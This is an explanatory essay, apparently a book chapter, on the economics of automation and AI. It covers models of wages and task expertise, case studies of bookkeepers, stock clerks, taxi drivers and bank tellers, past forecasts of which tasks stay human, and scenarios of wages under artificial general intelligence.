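If automation only reduced demand for a group's labor, wages would fall by about the same percentage throughout the group. If it also removed jobs that paid rents, meaning wages above what workers could earn elsewhere, the group's better-paid members would lose more. Within the groups that lost many tasks, wages fell by similar percentages among roughly the lowest-paid 40 percent of workers and fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles.

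When a group lost an extra 10 percent of its tasks, its basic wage fell about 15 percent relative to other groups. Losing high-rent jobs lowered its pay by nearly 4 percent more, or about 3 percent after adjusting for differences in working conditions. Acemoglu and Restrepo also looked for high-rent jobs directly, using signs such as low quit rates and large pay cuts after layoffs, and found that the groups most exposed to automation had moved out of them. They estimate that the jobs workers lost to automation had paid about 35 percent more than those workers' alternatives.

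They calculate that cost savings from automation raised US productivity by 3 percent over the whole period, but that the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of that gain. This is the least certain of their results because it depends on a model of the entire economy. Their evidence on wages is more direct, although they assume that workers near the bottom of each group earn no rents and that automation did not change how workers ranked within a group.

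The model also treats rents as fixed, so workers cannot save a job by accepting lower pay. Real workers sometimes can, but only if the machine is not much cheaper than they are. The bottle blowers cut their rates and still lost most of their jobs, because the Owens machine reduced the labor cost per bottle to about a fifteenth of what it had been.

In the example of the automated plant, a machine that replaces one operator for $300 a day is worth buying if the operator earns $450 but not if the operator earns $212.50. The machine also makes the next strike less costly for the employer. A well-paid job that remains after automation is therefore an obvious target for further automation, unless no machine can do the work or a contract or law prevents it. Workers who expect such a machine may do best to bargain over it early, while the employer still needs their cooperation, as the West Coast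 longshoremen did in 1960.

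## How automating part of a job changes pay for the rest

A machine that takes over part of a job can also change who is able to do the rest. After the Owens machine took over the bottle blower's craft, employers could quickly find people to do the remaining work. When bookkeeping software took over adding and filing, the remaining work needed someone who understood accounts. Economists have recently proposed two models of what then happens to pay. One is about how many people can do the remaining work, and the other is about how much that work adds to the product.

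### The hardest task left

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, assume that tasks have a ranking by difficulty. A worker can do any task at or below their own level of expertise but none above it. They also assume that tasks come in bundles, so that everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines don't. Professors, for instance, file their own travel receipts, because only the traveler knows what each expense was for. The hardest task left to people therefore decides who can enter the occupation:

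worker qualifies if: worker's expertise ≥ hardest task left to people

Suppose expertise runs from 0 to 1, with workers spread evenly along the scale, and the hardest task in a job is at 0.6. The 40 percent of workers at or above that level qualify. If machines take over everything up to 0.5, the same 40 percent qualify, but they get more done and their pay rises. Once a machine can also do the task at 0.6, only tasks that anyone can do remain. Workers from every other unskilled job can then move into this one, so pay drops suddenly and employment jumps.

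Automation can therefore raise a job's pay for years and then lower it. In the formal model, machines always automate tasks from easiest to hardest, but real machines sometimes automate the hardest task first. The same task can also be hard in one job and easy in another. Proofreading is one of an editorial assistant's more expert tasks but a minor chore for a professor, so proofreading software could lower the assistant's pay and raise the professor's.

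### Bookkeepers and stock clerks

In 1980, bookkeeping clerks and stock clerks both did a lot of routine work that computers would later take over. A model that only counts lost tasks would predict similar outcomes for both. The table uses Autor and Thompson's estimates, with hourly pay adjusted for inflation. The wage bill is the number of workers multiplied by hourly pay.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
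|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Their hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Their wage bill per hour | $21.2 million | $20.2 million | −5% |
| Stock clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |
| Their wage bill per hour | $7.7 million | $18.4 million | +139% |

Software took over bookkeepers' filing and arithmetic and left them with problems such as accounts that did not match. In stockrooms, it took over tracking and pricing, which had needed training, and left people to count goods and shelve them.

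Stock clerks' employment nearly tripled while their pay fell, which suggests that many more people had become able to do the job. Online shopping surely explains much of the job growth, but if employers had simply wanted more clerks, they would normally have had to pay more to attract them. This combination of rising employment and falling pay is the best evidence for the model in the two clerks' histories.

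Stock work may now be changing in the other direction. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of Amazon. The company's inventory systems took over much of the mental work of its warehouse workers, and it now plans to replace over half a million warehouse jobs with robots. If robots take over the lifting and carrying, the remaining jobs could be more technical and better paid, but there would be far fewer of them.

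### Measuring expertise with rare words

To test the model on more than two occupations, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that didn't depend on pay or schooling. They used the words in official job descriptions. Specialists develop their own terms for things they often discuss, so a description that can't avoid a word like "conduit" probably refers to work that takes training. Each word's score is:

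expertise score = 100 − 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

Here U is how often the word occurs per million words of school reading material, reduced if it appears in only a few subjects. "Luminance" scores 69.5, while "color", which is about a thousand times as common, scores 39. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it counts as less specialized than "elasticity" because writers use it in many subjects, whereas "elasticity" appears mostly in economics. Autor and Thompson adjusted some scores using a list of 3,000 words that fourth graders know, so that rare but simple words wouldn't get high expertise scores. They then averaged the scores for each task and each occupation.

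Across all 303 occupations, the scores predict pay well. Among occupations whose workers had similar schooling, a score one standard deviation higher went with about 14 percent higher pay in 1980 and 18 percent in 2018. The measure works less well for managers and executives. Descriptions of managers' work use vague phrases such as "prepare plans", and higher scores in this group went with lower pay.

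Autor and Thompson then compared the tasks in the government's 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with those in the 2018 edition of O\*NET. The two sources rarely describe a task in the same words, so they had a language model convert each description into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. They counted two descriptions as the same task if their numbers were close enough, and chose the cutoff after checking 600 proposed matches by hand. File clerks, for example, still put material into cabinets in 2018, but they had stopped punching data onto cards and started entering data into computers.

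### What happened to 303 occupations

Occupations that became more expert saw their pay rise and their employment fall relative to other occupations. Simply gaining tasks had a different effect, raising both. Autor and Thompson's estimates, which compare occupations within the same broad group, imply these changes:

| Change in an occupation's tasks | Relative pay | Relative employment |
|---|---|---|
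| Expertise rises by a tenth of a standard deviation | +1.8% | −5% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10 percent | +3.3% | +14% |

Occupations vary widely around these averages. Changes in expertise explain only about 4 percent of the differences in pay growth that remain after accounting for broad occupation groups and the number of tasks. The model is therefore much better at explaining the general tendency than at predicting pay in a particular occupation.

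Something other than automation could have changed both the tasks and the pay. To deal with this, Autor and Thompson looked at routine tasks, which made up 66 percent of the tasks that disappeared but only 17 percent of those that occupations gained. For each occupation, they calculated how its average expertise would change if it lost every routine task it had in 1977. Pay later rose in occupations where average expertise was predicted to rise, and fell by a similar amount where it was predicted to fall.

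The employment result is weaker. In this test, it is statistically significant only if the researchers leave out four occupations that shrank drastically: telephone operators, lathe operators, textile machine operators and a group of office machine operators. Autor and Thompson have a reason to treat these separately, since their model assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks no machine can do. The model therefore best describes jobs that survive automation, and it is little help in predicting which jobs those will be.

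It is also uncertain whether individual workers' pay rose. Average pay goes up when the less skilled clerks leave, even if the others earn the same as before, as in the example of the cashiers and their supervisors. This may explain some of the bookkeepers' 39 percent gain.

### Taxi drivers after satellite navigation

Since the 1850s, London has required its black cab drivers to pass a test called "the Knowledge". According to Quartz's *A London taxi driver needs to memorize 25,000 streets*, many people consider it the hardest test in the world. Satellite navigation automated the route-finding that the test measures and left the driving, which most adults can do. Autor and Thompson's model would predict more drivers and lower pay.

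That is roughly what happened in American cities after Uber arrived. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and his colleagues compared cities that Uber entered at different times. They found that self-employment in taxi services rose by 50 percent, while the hourly earnings of drivers employed by conventional taxi firms fell by up to 10 percent compared with cities that Uber had not yet entered (Oxford Martin School, 2017). A New York driver with decades of experience told Fortune (2016) that people who barely knew the streets could now do his job, and that he was leaving town because his income had fallen.

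Besides providing navigation, Uber matched drivers with passengers by phone and avoided the limits on taxi licenses, which in some cities had kept fares and earnings above what open competition would allow. Dashboard navigation devices were already common before Uber. The 10 percent is therefore the effect of the whole service, and much of it may have come from the end of licensing limits rather than from knowledge of the streets becoming less valuable. London still requires black cab drivers to pass the Knowledge test, but they now compete with Uber drivers, whose license doesn't require it.

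### When task qualities multiply

The other model is about how much a worker adds to the product. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, although almost everything else on board was working. The economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 theory of production after the O-ring. In it, one badly done step spoils the value of all the others, so the qualities of the steps are multiplied, not added.

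*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to the tasks within a single job. A worker has a fixed amount of time and does each task better with more of it. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend the freed time on the others. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

Take a job with two tasks, and suppose that the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it. Splitting the day evenly gives

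0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Now a machine takes over one task at a quality of 0.8. The worker spends the whole day on the other and brings it up to 1, so output is

0.8 × 1 = 0.8

Output has more than tripled. Even a machine worse than the worker could have raised it, as long as the machine's quality was above 0.25, half of what the worker managed before. At exactly 0.25, output would have stayed the same.

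Then a second machine comes along that can do the other task at a quality of 0.9. With both machines and no worker, output is

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

The worker now adds only 0.08, even though their skill and effort haven't changed. Before the second machine existed, the employer would have produced nothing without the worker, so the worker added the full 0.8.

Suppose a day's output would sell for $500 if its quality were 1, and each machine costs $30 a day. With one machine, the employer takes in $400 and pays $30 for the machine, so it could pay the worker up to $370 without losing money. Once the second machine is available, the employer can make a $300 daily profit without a worker, so it will pay the worker at most $70. This limit applies even if the employer never buys the second machine, because it can threaten to.

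Such a job can also end abruptly. Suppose the worker earns $100 a day and both machines have the same quality. At a quality of 0.80, the employer makes $270 with the worker and one machine, and $260 with two machines and no worker. At 0.85, it makes $295 with the worker and about $301 without. A slight improvement in the machines makes the job not worth filling, just when the worker is more productive than ever. Gans and Goldfarb conclude more generally that even if machines improve smoothly, firms may adopt them in sudden steps and several at a time.

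They also argue that the usual scores of an occupation's "exposure" to AI overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way, because the scores just add up the tasks that AI can do. This is right for jobs that keep an essential human task. But a score of 90 percent could understate the risk of job losses if machines that can do the remaining 10 percent are nearly ready.

In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas and a coauthor consider a company that would have to spend $10 million to connect a machine to its systems. The company has much more reason to do so if the machine takes over the last human task in a job than if it takes over one of 20, because it saves the wage only when no human tasks are left. So they worry more about truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who do seven or eight different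 things. That comparison depends on how many of the consultant's tasks stay human. If AI takes over the research, the data analysis and the slides, the consultant's job is also reduced to a few tasks.

### More output, but perhaps fewer workers

The focus mechanism raises output per worker, but that alone doesn't determine how many workers an employer will want. In the example, the first machine multiplies output per worker by 3.2, so the employer has to sell 3.2 times as much to keep everyone. Lowell's mills faced the same problem when weavers began to tend more looms, and a large increase in cloth sales solved it.

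In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a May 2026 remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. If that 10 percent expands to fill a lawyer's whole day, the lawyer can handle ten times as many cases. A law firm would then need ten times as much business to keep all its lawyers, unless they did each case more thoroughly and clients were willing to pay for that. Gans accepts that clients might want more and better legal work, but notes that the firm might also need fewer lawyers.

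### Bank tellers

Bank tellers are the best-known example of workers who survived the automation of their main task. The first American cash machine began operating in 1969, and by 2010 there were about 400,000. Yet Autor estimated in 2015 that the number of tellers had risen from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. Gans cites them as a reminder that demand often grows when firms reorganize work.

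Bessen, who also studied the Lowell weavers, gave the standard explanation. Cash machines cut the number of tellers in an average city branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened 43 percent more of them in cities. The tellers who remained spent less time counting out cash and more time selling loans and credit cards.

With 13 tellers per branch instead of 20, banks would have needed 54 percent more branches to keep the same number of tellers. The actual increase of 43 percent implies about 7 percent fewer tellers in those branches. Cash machines were also only part of the reason for the new branches, because in 1994 Congress made it much easier for banks to open them across state lines. Total US employment grew by about 40 percent between 1980 and 2010, so tellers' share of it fell by roughly a fifth even though their number rose.

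Then the number of tellers fell too, from roughly 600,000 in the late 2000s to about 350,000 by 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Customers had started to pay bills and deposit checks on their phones, and banks closed branches as fewer people visited them. Mergers after the 2008 financial crisis led to more closures.

The tellers' history shows that a machine can take over the central task of a job without reducing employment for several decades, but it doesn't show that the remaining tasks were safe. Cash machines replaced some of a teller's work in the branch. Once customers could bank on their phones, there was much less reason to have a branch at all. Neither model covers this kind of change, in which the remaining human tasks lose their value because customers no longer need the service they were part of.

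Tellers are also missing from Autor and Thompson's test of routine tasks. Autor and Thompson classified everything tellers did in 1977 as routine, which left no other tasks whose expertise they could calculate. Anyone relying on that classification in 1977 would have expected the job to disappear, but it still existed thirty years later.

### Where the models disagree

In both models, workers use the time freed by automation to get more done. In the basic O-ring model, all tasks are equally difficult and all workers can do them, so it doesn't matter which one is automated. But in Autor and Thompson's model, automating the hardest task opens the job to newcomers and lowers its pay.

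Gans expects that if AI sorts routine scans, radiologists could spend more time on difficult diagnoses and become more valuable. Autor and Thompson expect that if AI can diagnose complex conditions, doctors' pay could fall, because nurse practitioners could do more of the work if the law allowed it. Both could be right, since Gans is describing AI that does the easy part of the job, while Autor and Thompson are describing AI that does the hard part.

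The O-ring model gives the most an employer would pay to keep a worker, while the expertise model is about the least the employer can pay and still fill the job, which depends on who else could do it. A stock clerk with a scanner may well be worth more to a warehouse than a clerk with a clipboard was, but the warehouse doesn't have to pay more if thousands of other people can use the scanner too.

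Autor and Thompson would also explain the loss of bookkeeping jobs differently. In their model, employment falls relative to other occupations because too few people can do the harder work that remains. To get this result, they assume that customers respond strongly to lower prices. They acknowledge that productivity may instead have risen until customers had all the bookkeeping they wanted. This seems at least as likely, because a company needs only one set of books, however cheap bookkeeping gets.

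### When firms redraw the job

In both models, the employer keeps the old job and removes tasks from it. But an employer can also regroup the remaining tasks into different jobs. Gans gives the example of a hospital where AI starts to read scans. The hospital could have its radiologists both talk to other doctors about patients and monitor the AI, or it could give the consultations to a senior radiologist and hire a separate specialist to monitor the AI. Humans do the same tasks either way, but the second arrangement creates an oversight job that may pay much less than a radiologist earns.

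History suggests that how work is divided into jobs can matter more than the machine. In the factories covered by the 1899 survey, splitting crafts into narrow jobs deskilled the work far more than powered machinery did. A study of which shoemaking tasks steam power could do would have missed most of what happened to shoemakers if it assumed that their job stayed the same.

When jobs are redrawn, people can also lose tasks that they do better than the machine. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models work as a sequence of steps. AI can do some of these steps in an unbroken chain, and a person handles only the result. A longer chain needs fewer handovers but is more likely to go wrong and need repeating. In one of the paper's examples, a step costs 1.41 whether a person or AI does it alone. The cost per step falls to 1.00 in chains of two and 0.94 in chains of three, then rises to 1.00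 in chains of four. Giving AI three steps at a time is therefore cheapest, even though it has no advantage over a person on any single step.

A person who does one step in the middle of such a chain is therefore in a weak position even if they do it well, because keeping them adds two handovers. Someone who checks the result at the end is safer, although longer chains mean fewer results to check.

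### What language models may do to office pay

*Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models workers as good at different tasks, rather than simply more or less expert. One clerk may be excellent with records and awkward with customers, while a colleague is the reverse. Both have to do both tasks, so automating the records helps the clerk who is better with customers and hurts the one who is better with records, even though they have the same job title.

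Nobody records how good each worker is at each task, so Freund and Mann infer it from careers. Suppose software engineers only write code, while economists write code and reports. If someone has worked as both, their pay as an engineer indicates how well they code, and their pay as an economist then indicates how well they write. Someone who has only worked as an economist was probably not good enough at coding to earn more as an engineer. Freund and Mann sorted about 19,000 tasks into 38 types, then applied this reasoning to a long-running survey of Americans who were young adults in 1979.

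They then simulated what would happen if language models automated the tasks that a widely used 2023 study rated as most exposed, which were mainly tasks of processing information. Those tasks are most common in office and administrative jobs. The simulation produced three groups:

| Workers | What they do | What happens to their pay |
|---|---|---|
| Office workers who are best at processing information | Leave for their next-best occupation | Large losses |
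| Office workers who are best at dealing with customers or coordinating | Stay, and do more of what they are good at | Gains |
| People whose weakness in processing information had kept them out | Move into office jobs | The largest gains |

Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises in this simulation, but mostly because different people now hold the jobs. The people who had been best at the old job earn less elsewhere, so the higher average does not show that language models were good for office workers. Freund and Mann expect average pay to be more misleading for language models than it was for industrial robots, because people differ more in how well they process information than in how well they do the tasks that robots took over.

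The third group fits the expertise model's prediction that automating a difficult task lets in people whom the task had kept out. But here the newcomers don't necessarily lower everyone's pay, because they may be very good at the remaining tasks.

These predictions come from a model and depend heavily on the 2023 ratings. Newer AI models disagreed widely when they applied the same scoring rules. The gains for people who are good with customers also last only as long as companies want people for that work. Autor and Thompson point out that, for a short time, a person and a computer playing chess together could beat either one alone, but eventually the person no longer improved the computer's play. They think the same may now be happening in customer service.

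## Forecasts of which tasks would stay human

The O-ring and expertise models start from a known set of tasks that machines can do, but anyone choosing a career has to guess which tasks those are. Four well-known forecasts, made between 1960 and 2014, listed the tasks that computers would not take over, and enough time has passed to check them.

### Herbert Simon's corporation of 1985

Herbert Simon was a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel Prize in economics. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes a speech, written with his colleague Allen Newell, in which he said that machines could already think, learn and create. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* reproduces their predictions for the next ten years, including that a computer would become world chess champion and that a computer would prove an important new theorem.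 A computer beat the reigning champion in 1997, thirty years late, and AI has only recently begun to prove major new theorems.

Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, explains the forecast in Simon's 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" Simon expected that well before 1985 machines would be technically able to do any job in an organization. He expected them to match the brain's problem-solving within about a decade, but to take much longer to replace people's eyes, hands and legs.

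He still expected people to have work, because of comparative advantage. Suppose computers make investment decisions 100 times faster than executives but handle employees' grievances only 10 times faster. A company with a limited number of computers should use them for investment decisions and leave the grievances to executives, even though the computers are faster at both.

Simon also thought that engineers would often find it cheaper to simplify a machine's surroundings than to build a machine that could handle any surroundings. Railroads, for instance, laid tracks instead of inventing a locomotive that could cross rocky ground. People would handle whatever remained irregular, so he expected them to work in maintenance, design, personal services, the less routine parts of management, and hand work too varied to be worth automating.

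This described the next half century well, as American employment shifted from factories toward services. Simon was badly wrong about when computers would match human thinking, but the order in which he expected tasks to be automated now looks right. In late 2026, AI can write a competent report or computer program, while robots still struggle to tidy an unfamiliar room.

Langlois thought in 2002 that Simon's essay had held up remarkably well. He also predicted that it would keep making economic sense to build machines that each did a narrow range of things. Language models have since contradicted that prediction, because one model can draft a contract, fix a program and answer a customer.

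### A left turn against traffic

The second forecast came from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), the paper that introduced the distinction between routine and nonroutine work. Autor, Levy and Murnane expected computers to take over routine tasks but to make people more productive at solving unfamiliar problems and at complex communication.

Levy and Murnane explained the reasoning behind their forecasts in a 2004 book, which they summarized in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (2005). A computer can take over a task if someone can put the information it needs into a usable form and express the processing as rules. Issuing a boarding pass meets both conditions. They thought that turning a truck left against traffic met neither, because the driver combines sights, sounds and the feel of the brake pedal in ways that nobody can fully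 describe. They put writing a legal brief in the same category.

At the time, this was a reasonable view of driving. In March 2004, the US military held a race for driverless vehicles across about 150 miles of desert, and the best one covered a little over seven. But in 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, and by 2025 it was providing hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several American cities. People still drive nearly all trucks, so the forecast has held up longer for truckers' jobs than for what machines can do. Language models now draft legal briefs too, although lawyers remain responsible for what they file.

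Levy and Murnane came close to identifying what would overturn their examples. Their "rules" included patterns that a statistical model finds in past cases, and they mentioned neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. They described mortgage software that had learned from earlier loans to predict defaults. They also qualified their claim about driving and legal writing, which they said could not be reduced to rules "at least today". But they underestimated how much statistical models could learn with far more data and computing power.

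The forecast was largely accurate for the period before modern AI. Autor and Thompson found that most of the tasks that occupations lost were routine, while few of the tasks they gained were.

### Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published the most widely quoted forecast of the four. They and other machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model to predict those judgments from nine traits in the O\*NET database, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and applied it to 702 occupations. The model put 47 percent of American employment at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two".

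Frey and Osborne thought three kinds of work would be hard to automate: handling objects in irregular surroundings, creative work, and work that depends on understanding or persuading other people. They had seen Google's early self-driving cars, so they no longer considered driving safe from automation.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability of automation | What machines can do in late 2026 |
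|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 4% | Draft most kinds of text |
| Software developers (applications) | 4% | Write and test much of the code |
| Graphic designers | 8% | Produce usable images from a description |
| Taxi drivers | 89% | Drive passengers unaided in some cities |
| Roofers | 90% | Very little of the work on the roof |
| Restaurant cooks | 96% | A few standardized dishes |
| Cashiers | 97% | Take payment while customers do the scanning |

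This method was right about driving but wrong about creative work. The forecast also overestimated what robots could do, ranking hand sewing among the most automatable occupations even though cloth is still hard for machines to handle.

The 47 percent figure estimated the share of jobs that would become technically possible to automate, but many readers took it as a forecast of job losses. Millions of Americans still work as cashiers, one of the occupations rated at high risk. The economist Melanie Arntz and colleagues argued in 2016 that people in the same occupation do different tasks, many of them hard to automate. Using data on individual workers' tasks, they put only 9 percent of American jobs at high risk. Neither estimate predicted which office tasks language models would learn first.

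### Polanyi's paradox

People recognize faces easily but find it very hard to explain how they do it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, called this problem Polanyi's paradox and argued that so much work had survived computers because programmers can't write instructions for something that nobody knows how to explain.

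Autor expected people to keep the tasks that need flexibility, judgment and common sense. His examples included breaking an egg over a bowl, recognizing a bird from a glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph, forming a hypothesis and organizing a closet. He added that computers usually make these tasks more valuable, because most work needs several kinds of input and computers make the other inputs cheaper.

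AI can now identify birds, write persuasive paragraphs and suggest hypotheses worth testing. Breaking an egg and organizing a closet are still difficult for robots outside carefully arranged demonstrations. All five tasks depend on tacit knowledge, which people can't fully put into words, so that alone did not determine which ones machines would learn.

Autor knew that machine learning offered a way around the paradox, since a computer can infer unstated rules from examples of people's work, but he called the remaining challenges immense. People had published huge numbers of paragraphs and labeled photographs that computers could learn from, but there is no comparable record of what a hand feels when an eggshell cracks. Tasks that rely on knowledge nobody can explain are therefore still vulnerable to automation if people have left many recorded examples of that knowledge in use.

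In 1965 the economist Robert Heilbroner listed "checking" and "okaying" among the skills that new technology threatened, a forecast Autor cites as an example of exaggerated fear. Software did take over checking arithmetic and spelling. People went on judging whether a document made sense, though AI can now do some of that too.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Moravec's paradox is about how much computation a task takes, whereas Polanyi's is about whether people can explain how they do it. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve vision and movement, so people see and move without noticing how complicated it is. Arithmetic is a recent skill that people find hard, even though it takes very little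 computation.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned this idea into a measure of how exposed jobs are to AI. Three AI models rated more than 19,000 O\*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on four criteria:

- how much people differ in their ability to do the task, since evolution may have left larger differences in newer skills such as mathematics
- how much digital training data exists
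- how far the task depends on tacit knowledge
- whether the human brain has a built-in advantage over neural networks

A task's score is the average of its four ratings, coded so that a higher number means more exposure. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, with core tasks counted double.

Management, technical and scientific jobs scored as the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs as the least. Graphic designers were the third most exposed occupation, although Frey and Osborne had considered them fairly safe. Riggers, who set up lifting equipment, and power-line installers were among the least exposed. The scores were negatively related to Frey and Osborne's and had a correlation of 0.72 with the widely used 2023 ratings of language models.

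Schaal hopes the index will stay useful longer than measures based on what AI can do now, but it is too early to tell. Schaal wrote the theory after it was clear which tasks language models did well, and the 2023 ratings also came partly from a language model, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. The ratings for tacit knowledge also tended to fall as the other three rose.

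Even an accurate measure of what AI can do may predict employment poorly. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, scored how exposed occupations were to successive generations of AI and followed US employment until June 2026. Occupations whose exposure rose more did not lose jobs overall compared with the others, but their number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent for every 12 points of additional exposure on a 100-point scale. Most of that decline came from office and customer service work. Technical occupations contributed little, although AI had advanced most in them.

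Differences in remote work might explain up to half of the decline, and Dominski and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of it. In their scoring, people can keep an advantage in a task because it requires physical presence, trust, legal authority or tacit expert judgment. Physical presence and tacit judgment are about what machines can't do, while trust and legal authority are about whom customers and the law will accept.

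### Restrepo's bottlenecks

None of these forecasts shows that any task must stay human forever. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers what would happen if no task did. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do all valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, including physical work done by computer-controlled machines. He assumes that computing power is limited at any moment but grows without bound.

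Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its price rises without limit. He suggests producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science as examples. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow without more of it. Possible examples are hospitality, crafts, customer support and the work of judges.

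In this model, machines eventually work on every bottleneck task, though people may work on some of them too. Comparative advantage, the basis of Simon's argument, does not prevent this. If AI did only some bottleneck tasks and people did the rest, the AI's output would keep growing while the people's stayed fixed, and the shortage of human output would hold back the whole economy. It would then be worth using some of the growing computing power on the people's tasks too. Only supplementary work can stay entirely human, because a shortage of it doesn't stop growth.

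The cost of computing power sets a worker's pay:

highest wage = value of a unit of computing power × units needed to replace the worker

Each worker chooses the task that would take the most computing power to replace. Suppose replacing an hour of a worker's labor would take 10 units of computing power, and each unit could produce $3 of output elsewhere. Hiring the worker frees $30 worth of computing power, so the worker can earn up to $30 an hour. People in supplementary jobs that machines have not taken over earn less than this limit, because otherwise employers would automate those jobs.

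Suppose there are 100 such workers, equivalent to 1,000 units of computing power, and computers provide another 1,000. Workers receive half of all income. If computers instead provide 99,000 units, output rises fiftyfold and the workers' share falls to 1 percent, although each still earns $30 an hour. As computing power keeps growing, their share approaches zero.

Restrepo estimates that the world's computers can perform about as many operations per second as 1,000 to 100,000 human brains. Computing power would have to grow enormously to match the brains of everyone alive. But software can do a particular task with much less computation than a brain uses, so these figures are little help in predicting when any one job will disappear.

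How pay reaches its new level depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, companies automate gradually as it gets cheaper, and wages change smoothly. If computing power is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate a task, a breakthrough can change wages suddenly. Workers earn a premium as long as only they can do some essential tasks, and lose it once machines can do the last of them.

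Restrepo assumes that AGI systems work without human guidance, so the model includes no permanent role for people in checking AI output. If growth required more and more checking, checking would count as a bottleneck and machines would eventually do it too. The model therefore doesn't help predict whether systems that still make mistakes will need human checkers for a few years or for decades.

### Objections to the model

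In their *Discussion* of Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue that computing power can't replace athletes, because spectators care about human struggle and achievement. Restrepo expects that enough computing power would make up for most lost human contact. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a much better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. Both arguments are persuasive for their own examples, because sports fans want to watch people compete and patients mainly want to get well.

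Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing power will grow as easily as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessors improved by 52 percent a year around 2000 but only 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018, although specialized AI chips have kept improving faster. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper for some computer-vision tasks for decades, even if automation costs halved every year.

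In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) argues that if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate, people keep a constant share of income however much computing power grows. This result depends on the assumption that such a task exists. Moravec's paradox suggests only that physical tasks are expensive to automate, and provides no evidence that any are impossible to automate.

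Bara's numerical example assumes that replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as replacing an hour of mental work, and that computing power grows by about 22 percent a year. Machines could then take over the mental work after about 12 years and the physical work after 92. If computing power doubled every year, they could take over the physical work after about 27 years.

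### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask instead whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. They break work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs for each. In their model, the maximum complexity of the tasks machines can do rises steadily over time.

If human tasks have a maximum complexity, as the brain's finite capacity suggests, machines will eventually be able to do them all, and wages will collapse. If there is no maximum, some tasks will always remain for humans, and wages can rise forever if enough of the work is very complex. Otherwise, wages will still eventually collapse.

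Wages can also fall long before machines can do everything. The table describes a hypothetical economy with 100 workers and machines that can do the work of another 300, where output requires equal amounts of every task. It shows how much capacity is available for each percent of tasks if people do only what machines can't.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Machine capacity per 1% of tasks | Workers per 1% of remaining tasks | Which is scarce |
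|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 2.5 | Workers |
| 75% | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| 80% | 3.75 | 5 | Machines |

When more than 75 percent of tasks are automated, there are more workers than the remaining tasks need. Some have to compete with machines, which pulls everyone's pay down to what a machine would earn for the same work. Investment can make workers scarce again. With 80 percent of tasks automated, this happens once machine capacity exceeds 400. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the result of a race between automation and investment.

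In the first of four simulated scenarios, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and wages keep rising. Wages collapse in the second, where machines can do every task within 20 years, and in the third, where they can do so within five. In the fourth, AI quickly automates a large group of tasks but leaves many harder ones, so wages fall steeply and recover after enough investment.

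Society could also reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything. This would require far more jobs than the clergy and the courts provide now.

Their falling wages seem to contradict Restrepo's finding that workers as a group earn more after AGI than before, but he compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power. Today's workers already benefit from computers and are still scarce, so they have more to lose. Thompson and colleagues make a similar objection and consider it much less certain that workers would gain from full automation starting from today's economy.

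Total and average pay may also diverge, as in the example of the cashiers and their supervisors. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, find that as an economy approaches full automation, workers' total income can shrink while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

### Will people go the way of horses?

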